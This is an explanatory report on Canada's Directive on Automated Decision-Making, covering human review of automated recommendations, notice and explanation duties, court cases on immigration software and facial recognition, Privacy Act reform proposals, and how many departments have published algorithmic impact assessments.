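Fox Rothschild's *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025) summarises the EDPS report as saying that operators should be able to act independently and without fear of repercussions. The EDPS followed that report in May 2026 with a checklist on human intervention, which covers whether operators can override, suspend or disregard automated output, according to the law firm DLA Piper. Draft British guidance also requires the reviewer to understand the basis of the output, as the law firm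 Stevens & Bolton explains. IRCC's visa officers would struggle to meet that condition because the department hides the model's analysis from them.

An officer's formal authority to reject a recommendation can mean little if rejecting it is harder than accepting it. An officer who can accept with one click but must write a page and find a supervisor to reject has a reason to accept. Productivity targets can also discourage disagreement. Departments could look for these pressures by comparing the steps and time each choice takes, and by checking whether officers who often disagree receive worse performance reviews.

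#### Override rates

Two offices can have the same override rate and very different results. Suppose software makes 10,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 500 of them wrong, and officers in each office override 400:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 380 | 50 |
| Correct recommendations overturned | 20 | 350 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 140 | 800 |

Both offices override the software in 4% of cases. Office A removes most of the errors, while Office B leaves clients worse off than if nobody had intervened. Telling them apart requires an independent review of a random sample, including cases where the officer agreed with the software.

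A department could also add test files with deliberately wrong recommendations to officers' normal work. If officers caught 80 out of 100, the department would have direct evidence that they were checking. It would have to keep officers from recognising the test files, and remove the files before they affected anyone.

#### Time per file

Very short review times are a warning sign, but they need context. IRCC's 87% figure could mean that eligibility assessments take 87% less time, which would cut a 30-minute assessment to about 4 minutes, or that officers process files at 1.87 times the old rate, which would cut it to about 16. Either way, some of the saving is legitimate because officers no longer need to repeat work the system has done.

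The saving becomes a problem when the department also counts the officer as a check on that work. An officer with four minutes for a file can confirm that the security checks are complete, but probably cannot reconsider whether the applicant's job and savings make a return home likely. Departments could compare the time officers spend on simple and complicated files, and on correct and incorrect recommendations. If officers spend two minutes on every file, they are probably not examining the complicated ones.

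IRCC already has some of the information it would need for such tests. According to Das and colleagues, its visa assessment describes audit trails and a log of overrides but notes that many supporting materials are not public. The department could publish how many automatic approvals officers overturned, the share of files it sent for full review and the rate of disagreement in those reviews without revealing the rules it keeps secret to prevent fraud.

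## What is the affected person told?

Suppose someone applies online for a federal benefit, waits while software sorts the file, and then receives a refusal. The directive requires the department to give notice before the decision, an explanation afterwards, and information on how to challenge the result. Mabkhout's account of the 2025 text confirms all three duties. The breakdown by impact level comes from the 2023 text, which TBS set out in an appendix:

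| Stage | Level I | Level II | Levels III and IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | No notice | Plain-language notice | Plain-language notice and published documentation about the system |
| At any time | General explanation, published | General explanation, published | General explanation, published |
| With a refusal or regulatory action | No individual explanation | Individual explanation | Individual explanation |
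| To challenge the result | Any available recourse | Any available recourse | Any available recourse |

Neither TBS's scope guide nor its AIA page lists what a notice or explanation must now contain. The November 2024 draft would have changed the requirements for both, but the text changed after TBS consulted on it. For example, the duty to consult lawyers is clause 6.3.10 in the draft but 6.3.12 in current guidance. The draft's wording is therefore best treated as a proposal.

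### Notice before the decision

Under the 2023 text, a department must give the notice through every channel it uses to deliver the service, including its website, offices, mail and telephone lines. The notice is a general announcement, so the department does not have to write to each applicant. At Level II, one sentence saying that an automated system makes all or part of the decision would probably be enough. Neither the 2023 text nor the draft lets a client opt out and ask for a person to handle the file.

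At Levels III and IV, the department must also publish documentation on how the system's components work and how the system supports the decision. It must report the findings of any reviews or audits, and either describe the training data or link to an anonymised public copy. An applicant could then find out, for instance, that a model was trained only on online applications, and ask how well it handles paper ones.

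In its 2024 draft, TBS proposed telling clients that a system will make or assist the decision. "Assist" is clearer to someone whose file the software only sorts or summarises. The draft no longer listed "None" for notice at any level, so it would apparently have extended notice to Level I. At Levels III and IV, the notice would have directed clients to the general explanation, which would have included the results of reviews and audits. But the draft dropped the requirement to describe the training data.

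### The two explanations

The general explanation describes how the system works in general, not how it decided a particular case. The department publishes it through the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) and on its own website, where people can read it before they apply. The department gives the individual explanation to a client it has refused a benefit or service, or subjected to regulatory action such as a licence suspension. Both explanations are in addition to any reasons the law already requires.

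Before 2023, the directive required a "meaningful explanation" but did not define the term. Bitar and colleagues criticised this in their 2022 review and recommended criteria covering the system's role, data, processing and output. The 2023 version adopted these criteria.

| Explanation | 2023 text | November 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| General | The system's role; the input data, its source and how the department collected it; the criteria and processing; the output and how to interpret it; the principal factors behind a decision; recourse where appropriate | The same items, plus the results of any reviews or audits |
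| Individual | The system's role; the training data and the client's data, with sources and collection methods; the criteria and processing; the output and how to interpret it; a justification of the decision, including its principal factors; recourse where appropriate | The reason for the decision; how the system reached its output, including the principal factors, such as scores or weights; how officers used the output; a link to the general explanation |

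The draft would have made the individual explanation shorter and more useful. Most clients who are refused care more about the reason than about how the department collected its training data. The addition about officers would also help by telling the client whether an officer relied on a score or decided without it.

The rule on when a department must explain an individual decision leaves gaps. An applicant whom the software puts in the slow queue may wait months longer than others, but the department owes them no explanation because a delay is not a refusal. Job candidates may not be owed one either. TBS counts filtering résumés with AI as a covered use, but losing the chance of an interview is not clearly the denial of "a benefit or service". The 2023 extension to internal services therefore protects candidates less than it appears to.

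The 2023 text also required departments to release government-owned custom source code, with exceptions for sensitive data and for material exempt from access-to-information law. The draft omitted this duty. Few clients could learn much from the code, but researchers and lawyers could use it to check whether the published explanation was accurate.

### A refusal letter written two ways

The following explanation is invented, as is the home repair grant it concerns. It covers each item that the 2023 text requires in an individual explanation:

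> An automated system compared the address on your form with your tax and Employment Insurance records, using a model trained on officers' past decisions. It rated the match "low", so an officer had to check where you live. The officer refused the grant because your lease ended on 31 March and you sent nothing to show that you lived in the home on 1 July, as the rules require. Within 60 days, you can send a newer lease or a utility bill and ask us to reconsider.

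A generic refusal, also invented, might read: "After careful review, we have determined that you do not meet the eligibility requirements for this grant."

The first letter tells the client what evidence is missing. If the tax records show an old address, the client can correct that too. After the second, generic letter, the client may send the same expired lease again or give up. That letter also hides the software's part in the decision, so a client who had missed the notice would still not know that software was involved.

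The longer letter takes more work to write, but a department can standardise much of it. The description of the system and its data would be the same for every applicant, while the rating, the evidence and the reason would change.

### What two departments tell people

The directive requires the government to tell Employment Insurance claimants very little. Employment and Social Development Canada assessed a model that predicts whether recalculating a claim would change it, and listed the notice requirement as "None" because the model is at Level I. An almost identical earlier model was at Level II, where the directive's 2023 text requires notice.

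When the model closes an item, the benefit stays the same. As a result, there is no refusal that needs explaining, and nothing prompts a claimant who is owed more money to ask for a recalculation.

The published assessment contains some of what a general explanation needs. For example, it says that the new process gives priority to active claims, which people with older claims might want to know. But the department classifies the model as "content generation". The Government of Canada's form includes sorting and triage in that category, but most readers would take it to mean software that writes text.

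Visa applicants should receive more, because IRCC rates its visa system at Level II. The department's web page on automation describes the stages of sorting and approval, which gives part of a general explanation. The published assessments add detail. The World Privacy Forum spoke to an immigration lawyer who uses them, but an applicant without a lawyer is much less likely to find them.

The individual explanation is harder for IRCC to give, because it hides the model's analysis from the officers who write refusals. The directive also covers software that only sorts files, so it applies even if IRCC's system never refuses anyone. IRCC could meet part of the requirement with a standard sentence saying that the system did not identify the application as routine, so an officer assessed it in full. This would describe the system's role and output without revealing the rules that IRCC keeps secret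 to prevent fraud.

The officer's own reasons matter more to most refused applicants. A standard template, of the kind immigration lawyers have criticised, might say only that the officer doubts the applicant will leave Canada after the visit. That gives the ground for refusal, but the applicant also needs to know whether the problem was a bank statement, a job letter or something else.

### When a model has no short list of reasons

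Some models, such as the Employment Insurance random forest, are easy to describe in general but hard to explain in a particular case. Suppose the forest has 500 decision trees, and 290 of them predict no change to a claim. Each tree may have reached its prediction by a different route, so no single chain of reasons leads to the result. This may be why the department could describe its method as easy to explain while acknowledging that the system cannot produce reasons for its outputs.

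Developers can only estimate which facts most influenced an output, and different methods can rank the same facts differently. Bitar and colleagues cite a TBS guideline that separates explainability from interpretability. Explainability involves techniques for approximating how a model reaches an output, and interpretability is the extent to which people can communicate and understand that process. For example, a chart of 200 weighted variables might help a data scientist but be meaningless to someone the department refused a benefit.

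One alternative is to tell clients what would have changed the result. In a February 2025 ruling on data protection law, the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested that it could be appropriate to explain how far a change in the personal data would have led to a different outcome. It also held that merely handing over an algorithm is not a sufficient explanation. The ruling does not bind Canadian departments, but they could take this approach. The invented letter, for example, could add that the rating would have been higher if the client's tax records had shown the address on the form.

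This method is limited because several different changes might reverse the same result, and some may be beyond the client's control, such as being five years older. The method also shows what would change the model's output, which may differ from what the law requires. If a model gives a low score to people who move often, telling a client to move less would not justify refusing a grant that has no condition about moving.

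An officer's reasons can also be accurate but incomplete. If a fraud score leads an officer to search a file more closely and notice that a document is missing, the omission may justify the refusal. But another applicant with the same document missing and a lower score might have received the grant. A letter that mentions only the missing document doesn't tell the applicant that the score prompted the closer search.

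The AIA includes questions about whether the algorithm is hard to interpret and whether the system can produce reasons. An unfavourable answer can affect the score without blocking the project. But at Levels II to IV, the department still has to explain each refusal, so it is best to deal with these problems before choosing a model. The department could use a simpler model, as IRCC did when it kept its decision tree, or let the software approve applications and leave refusals to officers who work from the full file.

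The Algorithmic Impact Assessment covers whether the audit trail identifies the system version behind each decision and records information that can help explain it. Without these records, a department that has since retrained its model may be unable to work out why it refused someone six months earlier.

### How to challenge the result

Current TBS guidance lists providing "applicable recourse options" as a duty at every impact level. The options depend on the programme and may include an internal reconsideration, an appeal under the programme's statute, or judicial review. People refused a work permit, for example, can reapply or go to court.

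The directive does not appear to create any new appeal. The 2023 text requires departments to provide the recourse options that are "available" to clients, which limits the duty to existing options. The 2024 draft refers to "informing" clients of their options and would have required those options to be timely, effective and easy to access. TBS's current wording is closer to the 2023 text, so it is unclear whether the Treasury Board adopted that improvement. A directive cannot give a tribunal powers that Parliament has not granted. The Treasury Board could order departments to set up internal reviews, but neither version requires them.

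A department filling out the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) can answer "no" when asked whether clients have a recourse process. The form lists giving clients all the documents and information behind a decision as an optional extra protection. A refused applicant may therefore receive a summary of the evidence and have to request the rest.

Neither the 2023 text nor the 2024 draft suspends a decision while the client challenges it, and TBS's guidance on the 2025 text does not mention a suspension. Suppose a department stops a disability benefit on 1 March, the client asks for reconsideration on 10 March, and the department restores the benefit on 1 July. The client goes four months without payments unless the programme's own rules continue them or a court intervenes. A clear explanation could shorten that period by helping the client send the right evidence the first time.

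## Can a court enforce the directive?

A client cannot normally win in court just by proving that a department broke the directive. TBS acknowledges in its consultation paper *2026 Review of the Privacy Act* (2026) that the directive "is not law". On judicial review, a judge examines whether a decision was lawful, reasonable and fairly made. Breaking an internal instruction does not by itself make a decision unlawful, unreasonable or unfair, but it can help show that the decision was.

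The Supreme Court of Canada distinguished between directives and the general duty of fairness in two cases involving a prisoner named Martineau. He lost in 1977, when a majority held that the directives on prison discipline were instructions to staff and did not count as law. He succeeded in 1979, when the Court held that the prison's disciplinary board still had a general duty to treat him fairly and that a court could intervene if it did not.

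### Three ways a breach could matter

A client could argue that the directive created a legitimate expectation. In *Agraira* (2013), a Libyan man asked a minister to let him stay in Canada even though he had belonged to an opposition group that officials linked to terrorism. The immigration department had published guidelines on how it would process such requests. The Supreme Court held that the guidelines set out a clear procedure and entitled him to expect officials to follow it. He still lost because officials had followed the procedure and the minister's refusal was reasonable.

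For this argument to succeed, the government's promise must be clear, unambiguous and unqualified. It must also concern procedure, since a legitimate expectation cannot entitle anyone to a particular result. The guidelines in *Agraira* came from a manual for immigration staff, so the argument need not fail just because the directive is addressed to officials.

The client could also rely on procedural fairness directly. *Baker* (1999) lists the factors that determine how much process the law requires, and the stakes for the person are only one of them. A court might treat the directive as evidence of what a department can reasonably provide, but the court sets the standard. That standard is low in visa and work permit cases, as *The Federal Court's dismissal of repetitive challenges to C-11 work permit refusals* (Yazdani, 2026) notes in discussing a January 2026 decision.

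The remaining route is reasonableness review under *Vavilov* (2019), which sets the current framework for judicial review. A decision must rest on a coherent chain of reasoning that is justified by the facts and the law. Judges read an official's reasons in light of published policies, and an official who departs from established practice must explain why.

The table applies these arguments to possible breaches. Its assessments are inferences from the general law, because the court rulings discussed below do not appear to rest on the directive or an AIA.

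| Breach | Best argument | Likely strength |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal letter gives no real explanation | The reasons do not justify the result | Strong, because *Vavilov* may lead to the same outcome without the directive |
| Software makes the final decision at Level III | The client could expect a human decision | Fairly strong, if the client can prove what happened |
| The department gave no notice of the system | The client could not respond to its output | Depends on what the client would have said |
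| Nobody carried out a peer review | A reviewer would have found the flaw that affected this case | Weak without evidence of the flaw |
| The AIA is late or missing | The department ignored its own procedure | Weak, because the AIA concerns the system more than the client's case |

Courts can therefore best enforce the duties that clients experience directly. The duties to test and review a system, which protect many people at once, are much harder to enforce through one person's case.

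### Scassa's analysis and the case for an internal rule

Teresa Scassa, the law professor who criticised the original exclusion of federal employees, examined the directive in *Administrative Law and the Governance of Automated Decision Making* (2021). In his master's thesis, *Fair Process* (2025), the lawyer William Tao reports that her article described the AIA as a "sliding scale of impact and obligation", which is also how procedural fairness works. She also found it unclear what the original directive covered, for example whether it applied to a decision about allocating resources or the outcome of an environmental assessment.

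Tao reports that several scholars consider the directive largely unenforceable, citing a 2021 chapter by the legal scholar Lorne Sossin. Tao himself is harsher, arguing that the directive helps departments adopt automation but does very little for public governance. He wants Parliament to put procedural protections into the immigration statute.

Paul Daly, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, gives the main argument for soft law in *Accountable Automated Decision-making*, a post on his blog Administrative Law Matters. "Hard law is static law," he writes, so it suits changing technology poorly. Detailed procedural codes can tie officials to requirements that new technology has made obsolete. The Treasury Board's frequent revisions of the directive support his point that soft law can change faster.

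An internal rule can also govern choices that courts rarely see. A judge reviewing one refusal is unlikely to learn that the department rejected a more accurate model or never tested the software in French. The directive's testing and peer review duties apply to those choices before the department uses the software to make decisions.

The need for quick updates is a good argument for keeping the technical detail in a directive. It is less convincing for basic duties such as notice, explanation and human review, which would not become outdated quickly. Parliament could put those duties in a statute and let the Treasury Board set the details. The Board's freedom to update the rules also lets it weaken them without a vote in Parliament.

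### The Chinook cases

Most of the relevant rulings concern Chinook, IRCC's spreadsheet tool. In *Haghshenas* (2023), an officer in Ankara refused a man a work permit because the officer was not satisfied he would leave Canada when the permit expired. The man argued that the decision was based on artificial intelligence. According to the excerpt published by BC Injury Law, Justice Brown accepted that the decision had "input assembled by artificial intelligence", although IRCC says Chinook contains none. He still upheld the process because a visa officer had made the decision.

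CILA, an association of immigration lawyers, quotes his reasoning in *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision making*. He called the use of AI "irrelevant" because an officer had made the decision and the court's task was to review that decision for fairness and reasonableness. To hold otherwise, he said, would "elevate process over substance".

The directive takes almost the opposite approach, because TBS also counts partial automation. A department could therefore breach the directive by failing to assess a tool that a judge following *Haghshenas* would consider irrelevant.

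Later judges have followed *Haghshenas* but have still examined whether the officer dealt with the evidence. The table draws on Karas and Asadi's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (2026) and Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI*.

| Case | The problem alleged | What the court found |
|---|---|---|
| *Raja* (2023) | Chinook made the officer's assessment unfair | No evidence that the tool caused the officer to miss a key consideration |
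| *Safarian* (2023) | The refusal consisted largely of standard wording | Standard wording is allowed, but these reasons were illogical, so the court set the decision aside |
| *Khosravi* (2023) | The officer did not respond to a detailed study plan | The officer had not properly considered the plan; the judge did not find that Chinook caused this |
| *Espinosa Cotacachi* (2024) | Fast, similar refusals for a whole family showed that software had decided | Speculation; the family had relied on the same documents |
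| *Pjetracaj* (2025) | The officer had handed the decision to Chinook | No evidence that the officer had used it, and "clear evidence" of its effect was necessary |

The applicants in *Safarian* and *Khosravi* succeeded because of faults evident in the written reasons, so they did not have to prove how the software worked. The same was true in *Mehrara* (2024), which also shows how hard that proof can be to get. An officer refused a study permit to an Iranian applicant, a self-employed workshop manager, doubting that the applicant had a sensible reason to study. The officer's notes mentioned "Chinook 3+", and the applicants asked for the working notes, the spreadsheet and any risk indicators the tool had displayed.

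Justice Battista declined, as Daly explains in *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The judge considered working notes only marginally relevant because judicial review concerns the reasons an officer gives. The spreadsheet only organised information that was already in the main file. The officer had testified that she did not know what the risk indicators were, and the file showed that none had been flagged. The judge still set the refusal aside because the officer had not dealt with detailed evidence about the applicant's career and study plans.

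He left room for a stronger case, writing that concerns about bias could arise if IRCC's Integrity Trends Analysis Tool produced problematic risk categories and Chinook displayed them to officers. But the evidence before him indicated that IRCC had a firewall and an anti-bias process between the two tools. He also warned that systematically deleting material from Chinook was not best practice.

These rulings create a circular problem. A client needs evidence that software affected the decision, but the department holds that evidence, and the court may not order its release unless the client can already point to a problem. *AI and accountability* (Karas, 2026) makes a similar criticism. The courts' approach has a reasonable basis, since thousands of applicants could otherwise demand the department's technical records merely because an officer used a spreadsheet. But it works poorly when software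 makes an error that doesn't show in the reasons, such as putting a file in the wrong queue.

Daly concludes that judicial review is not the best way to find out how departments use technology, and suggests access-to-information requests and changes to statutes instead.

### Barre and the facial recognition cases

Clients have had more success when the government used a technical match as evidence against them. In *Barre* (2022), two women had received refugee status as Somalis. The government applied to cancel it, arguing that they were Kenyans who had entered Canada on study permits under other names. Its evidence included photographs of the women beside those of two Kenyan students.

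The women suspected that the Canada Border Services Agency had found the match with Clearview AI's facial recognition software. They cited a study in which facial analysis programs misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time, compared with 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The study tested software that classifies gender, not software that matches faces, but it gave them a reason to question the method. The government relied on the Privacy Act to refuse to disclose how it had made the comparison. The refugee tribunal agreed, and also reasoned that the agency would "certainly" not have used Clearview because the company had stopped offering its service in Canada.

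The Federal Court (2022) found the decision unreasonable. Justice Go noted that the section the tribunal cited concerns the federal police when they work for a province or municipality, and applies when someone requests their own personal information, neither of which was the case here. The tribunal had also ignored contrary evidence and given inadequate reasons for finding "great similarities" between the faces. The court could reach these conclusions without proof that the agency had used facial recognition.

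*Abdulle* (2023) involved similar facts, but the woman lost. Christian, in *AI Facial Recognition Technology in the Canadian Immigration System*, attributes much of the difference to Abdulle not having asked the tribunal to order disclosure, as the women in *Barre* had. The government said it had used "traditional investigation techniques", and Justice Mosley treated Abdulle's claim about facial recognition as speculation. The border agency later told Christian that it did not use the technology in immigration enforcement.

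In July 2024, the court went further in the case of Abdiqani Ibrahim Ali, whom the government had also accused, based on photo matching, of being Kenyan. Hiiraan Online's *Did Canada use facial recognition software to strip this Somali refugee* (2024) reports that the court demanded a higher standard of disclosure from authorities seeking to strip a former refugee of protection and permanent residence.

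These cases differ from the visa cases partly because losing refugee protection can lead to removal from Canada. The software's role also differs. A photo match is evidence that a person must have a chance to answer, while a sorting result may never appear in the case against them. Under the directive, both can be part of an automated decision, but the courts are much more likely to require disclosure of the match.

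### What a statutory duty changes

*Ewert* (2018) shows what a client can do when Parliament has made a duty law. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, challenged five psychological and statistical tools that the federal prison service used to assess risks such as reoffending. He argued that nobody had shown they worked properly for Indigenous people. The service had known about this concern since 2000 but kept using the tools without adequate research.

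A statute required the service to take all reasonable steps to make its information about prisoners "as accurate, up to date and complete as possible". The Supreme Court issued a declaration that the service had breached this duty. Ewert only had to show that the service knew of a serious doubt about the tools and failed to investigate it, not that the tools were biased against him. But his constitutional claims failed, and the Court did not ban the tools.

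The directive contains a similar duty to test systems and data. If Ewert could have relied only on such an internal rule, he would have had to show that the untested tools made a particular decision unfair or unreasonable.

The Privacy Act might offer a partial substitute. Section 6(2) requires federal institutions to take all reasonable steps to keep the personal information they use in decisions accurate, up to date and complete. This wording is very close to the prison statute's, so a client could argue that the *Ewert* reasoning extends to an untested score about a person. Enforcement would be difficult, because the Act itself allows people to go to the Federal Court only over access to their information.

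### Deadlines, stays and decisions that have taken effect

Clients have little time to prepare a case. They usually have 30 days to seek judicial review after a department communicates a federal decision. In immigration matters, the deadline is 15 days for decisions made in Canada and 60 days for those made abroad, and the applicant needs the court's permission to proceed. A judge can extend these deadlines. Departments normally have 30 days to answer an access request, so someone refused a work permit in Canada may have to file before learning what part software played.

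Clients must usually finish any adequate appeal or reconsideration first. Starting a court case does not normally suspend the decision, so a client who needs it suspended has to ask for a stay and meet the three-part test from *RJR-MacDonald* (1994):

1. The case raises a serious issue, which usually means only that it is not frivolous.
2. The client would suffer irreparable harm before the court could decide the case.
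3. The harm to the client without a stay would outweigh the harm that a stay would cause to others, including the public.

If a department stops a disability benefit, the government could argue that back pay would repair the loss. The client would have a better case for irreparable harm with an eviction notice and proof that the missing payments caused it. A general statement that the software might be wrong would not be enough.

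When a department refuses someone a visa or a new benefit, a stay is little help, because suspending the refusal does not grant the application. The applicant would need an interim order requiring the department to act, and the Supreme Court has set a higher bar for such orders, requiring a strong initial case rather than just a serious issue.

If the client wins, the judge usually cancels the decision and sends it back for a new one, which can be another refusal. The Federal Court did this in a 2025 case about a year of autism therapy for a child, after moving up the filing deadlines and the hearing because time was short. A court may also leave an unfair decision in place if a fair process would have produced the same result. The Federal Court did so in February 2026 in a case about immigration admissibility, according to *Federal Court upholds immigration admissibility referral despite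 procedural fairness breach* (Singh, 2026).

Winning in court may achieve little for someone who has already been removed from Canada. If a court cancels a removal order after the government has carried it out, the immigration statute can entitle the person to return at public expense, but that helps only if the person is still safe and able to travel. The Federal Court of Appeal held in *Solis Perez* (2009) that a challenge to a pre-removal risk assessment becomes moot once the person has left. A client who wants compensation for other losses generally has to bring a separate lawsuit and prove a legal wrong, and breaching the directive is not one in itself.

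### Records a challenger could use

The directive may help clients most by creating evidence. A client can download a published Algorithmic Impact Assessment without a court order and use it to identify the system, its data and the safeguards the department claims to have adopted. Judges normally consider only the material the official had when deciding, but they make exceptions, including for evidence of an unfair process.

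For example, if the department states in the AIA that officers read the full application, but the refusal overlooks a central document, the client can point to the contradiction. A peer review might show that the department knew about a flaw before launch. At Level II and above, the client can also compare the individual explanation with the officer's notes.

The 2023 TBS text also requires records that departments do not have to publish. Departments must document their systems' decisions and make sure the data those systems use and generate can be traced. When they license commercial software, they must preserve the government's right to access and test it for a court case. A department therefore cannot tell a judge that its supplier will not allow an examination, but the rule gives the client no right to conduct one. Legal privilege would normally keep a department's legal advice on the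 system confidential.

These records would have been useful to the applicants in *Mehrara*, who asked for working material from the tool. If the directive covers Chinook, the documentation duty gives future applicants another reason to object when IRCC deletes such material. They would still have to persuade a judge that the material was relevant.

### Proposals to put the duties into statute

Bill C-36, which the government introduced on 15 June 2026, would not give clients of federal departments these rights. Gittens, Promislow and colleagues (2026), in *Bill C-36 and Canadian Privacy Reform*, explain that it would replace the private-sector privacy law. Parliament Audit, in *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026), says the bill includes protections against automated decision-making but does not expect it to take effect until about 2030.

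The more relevant proposal is TBS's review of the Privacy Act, which governs more than 250 federal institutions, compared with about 100 under the directive. The TBS consultation paper proposes that institutions should have to:

- notify people when a system uses their personal data to make or support a decision that directly affects them
- explain, on request, how the system supported the decision and which personal data it used
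- let people ask for a human review if they believe the system made a mistake or used wrong or incomplete data.

TBS also proposes letting individuals and the Privacy Commissioner go to the Federal Court over a wider range of privacy violations. Together, these changes would let a client enforce some of the directive's duties without first proving that a decision was unreasonable. They could also apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, which the directive does not cover.

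The proposals, however, leave out much of the directive, including peer review, bias testing and the AIA. They cover only personal data, so a business refused a licence might gain nothing. A human would review a decision only after the client asked, and the paper does not propose suspending the decision in the meantime.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) supports the notice requirements and the wider access to court, including damages where appropriate. It also wants a legal duty to assess the privacy risks of high-impact AI systems. Its main objection is to the limits on enforcement under the proposal, which would let the Commissioner require an institution to publish a plan for correcting a violation but not dictate what the plan contained. The office warns that this could replace "one non-binding mechanism with another" and asks for the power to issue binding orders.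 The Canadian Bar Association also wants the law to address bias and the weaknesses of human review, according to CBA National's *Bringing the Privacy Act into the digital age* (2026).

The consultation closed on 10 July 2026, and the Government of Canada (2026) plans to publish a report on the findings in winter 2026–27. Amending the Act would then require a bill. Parliamentary committees recommended modernising the Act in 1987, 2009 and 2016, and TBS acknowledges that past reviews did not lead to meaningful updates.

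## Do departments comply, and who checks?

Courts rarely learn whether a department tested its software or commissioned a peer review, so most of the checking has to happen inside government, and very little of it is public. Nobody appears to have published a compliance rate, and outsiders cannot calculate one because no public list shows which systems the directive covers. They can, however, count the published assessments and, since November 2025, the AI systems that departments have entered in a federal register.

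### Published assessments

Departments had completed an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for only two systems by March 2021, almost a year after the first compliance deadline. *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*, a 2024 article by researchers in The Conversation, put the number of published assessments at 18. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* put it at 22 as of 14 August 2024.

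Departments released at least six more over the next 15 months, according to Government of Canada records on the Open Government Portal. That brings the total to at least 28 by November 2025, assuming no department has withdrawn one. The true figure may be higher, since this is a tally of individual records, not an official count.

The portal records and IRCC's replies to Parliament identify 23 of the 28:

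| Department or programme | Assessments | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| IRCC | 10 | Visas, permits, spouses, refugees and other immigration work |
| Employment and Social Development Canada | 3 | Employment Insurance recalculations (two) and inspections of employers of temporary foreign workers |
| Veterans Affairs Canada | 2 | A mental health benefit and disability benefits |
| Royal Canadian Mounted Police | 2 | Sorting of images and videos, and transcription of audio files |
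| Canada Border Services Agency | 1 | A smartphone app for reporting remotely, with facial recognition |
| Passport programme | 1 | Facial recognition |
| Public Health Agency of Canada | 1 | Recognition of vaccination records in the ArriveCAN travel app |
| Public Services and Procurement Canada | 1 | An assistant for staff clearing a backlog of pay cases |
| Transport Canada | 1 | Risk screening of air cargo before loading |
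| TBS | 1 | A staffing pilot using software from the company Knockri |

Immigration accounts for almost half of the identified assessments. IRCC told Parliament in 2023 that it had published more than any other department. The count alone doesn't show whether this is because IRCC automates more decisions about clients, follows the rule more carefully, or faces more pressure from lawyers who read the results.

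Eleven of the 23 published assessments have a known impact level. Ten are at Level II, including eight from IRCC, and the later Employment Insurance model is at Level I. No Level IV system is known, but one may exist, since the levels of the other 12 assessments remain to be checked. If those 12 follow the same pattern, the rule that a human must make the final decision has rarely, if ever, applied, because it starts at Level III.

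### The AI Register

The federal government published its first AI Register on 28 November 2025. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025), 42 institutions contributed more than 400 systems, from early research projects to tools in daily use. The entries draw on existing government data that departments checked. The register leaves out AI built into low-risk commercial products, such as spell checkers.

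*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that 44% of the systems were in development and 39%, or about 160, were in production. Employees were the main users of 86% of the systems. About 21% used personal information, and 24% of the entries did not specify their data.

The register lists only what departments contribute. The directive covers about 97 institutions and the register has 42 contributors, so at least 55 of the covered institutions have no entry. The number is probably higher, because the 42 include bodies outside the directive, such as the Canada Revenue Agency. Some of the missing institutions may use no AI worth listing, while others may not have reported what they use.

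Researchers had been trying to document government automation for years before the register appeared. Das and colleagues cite work by Joanna Redden, who used freedom-of-information requests to study how Canadian governments adopted big data. Such systems were hard to trace because records were fragmented and governments disclosed little voluntarily. The register saves researchers some of that effort, but they still have to find out separately which systems affect decisions about clients.

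### Why the gap is not a compliance rate

Dividing 28 assessments by 409 systems gives about 7%, but the result is meaningless as a measure of compliance. Many of the listed systems do not need an AIA:

- Systems in development owe a published assessment only before launch.
- Tools such as AgPal Chat, which answers questions about farming programmes, and software for legal research do not normally support a decision about a client.
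- The Canada Revenue Agency's system for detecting fraudulent transactions belongs to an institution outside the directive.
- Some systems are old enough to be exempt. Federal AI dates back at least to 1994.

The figures also differ in the other direction because the directive covers software without AI. IRCC reported that three of its first seven assessed systems used no AI: the tools for in-Canada work permits, privately sponsored refugees and emergency travel from Ukraine. A department could therefore comply fully with the directive for a system that does not belong in an AI register. Some published assessments also cover projects that have ended or were still prototypes, such as the one-time sorting of Employment Insurance claims.

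Excluding all the tools that only employees use would be a mistake, because they can still influence what happens to a client. One entry describes a system that highlights "essential details" for officers reviewing employers' requests to hire temporary foreign workers. Another describes security screening software at the Canada Border Services Agency that identifies areas of concern. Both sound like partial automation under TBS's scope guide, although the screening software may qualify for the national security exclusion.

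If a fifth of the roughly 160 systems in production supported administrative decisions and met the other tests, departments would have to complete about 32 assessments. If three-fifths did, they would have to complete about 96. The existing total would look respectable against 32 but poor against 96, and the register does not contain enough information to show which share is closer to the truth.

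The register entry for SSAName3, a border agency tool, does not show whether the agency owes an AIA for it. The tool searches for similar names across databases to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 collections of personal information, more than any other system in the register. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat lists this kind of fuzzy matching as a covered use when the results go to an officer. But the agency may have bought the tool before April 2020 or may treat it as a national security system, and either could exempt it.

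While the government was designing the register, Teresa Scassa wrote in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that departments are supposed to publish their Algorithmic Impact Assessments (AIAs) on the portal, and that some are there. She proposed linking each register entry to its AIA and to any privacy or gender-based analysis, or at least recording whether the department had done one. The register fields that Das and colleagues describe include a system's purpose, users, status, data sources and developer, but not its impact level or AIA.

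If the register also stated whether the directive applies to each system and, if not, why, outsiders could find covered systems that have no assessment and challenge doubtful claims of exemption. Departments already have to decide whether the directive applies. TBS planned to consult the public on the register during 2026, so it could still add these two fields.

More broadly, Das and colleagues find that the register's entries describe efficiency and technical features but rarely explain how staff learn to interpret the output or what they do when it is wrong. They conclude that the register risks offering "visibility without contestability". Because they studied the descriptions rather than the systems, their findings show what departments disclosed, not how well they trained staff.

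### Late and missing assessments

A late publication date does not always indicate a breach, because before 2023 the directive did not make clear when a department had to release its AIA. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation paper, identified this as a problem and noted that departments relied mostly on ad hoc guidance. The 2023 amendments required departments to publish the AIA before launch.

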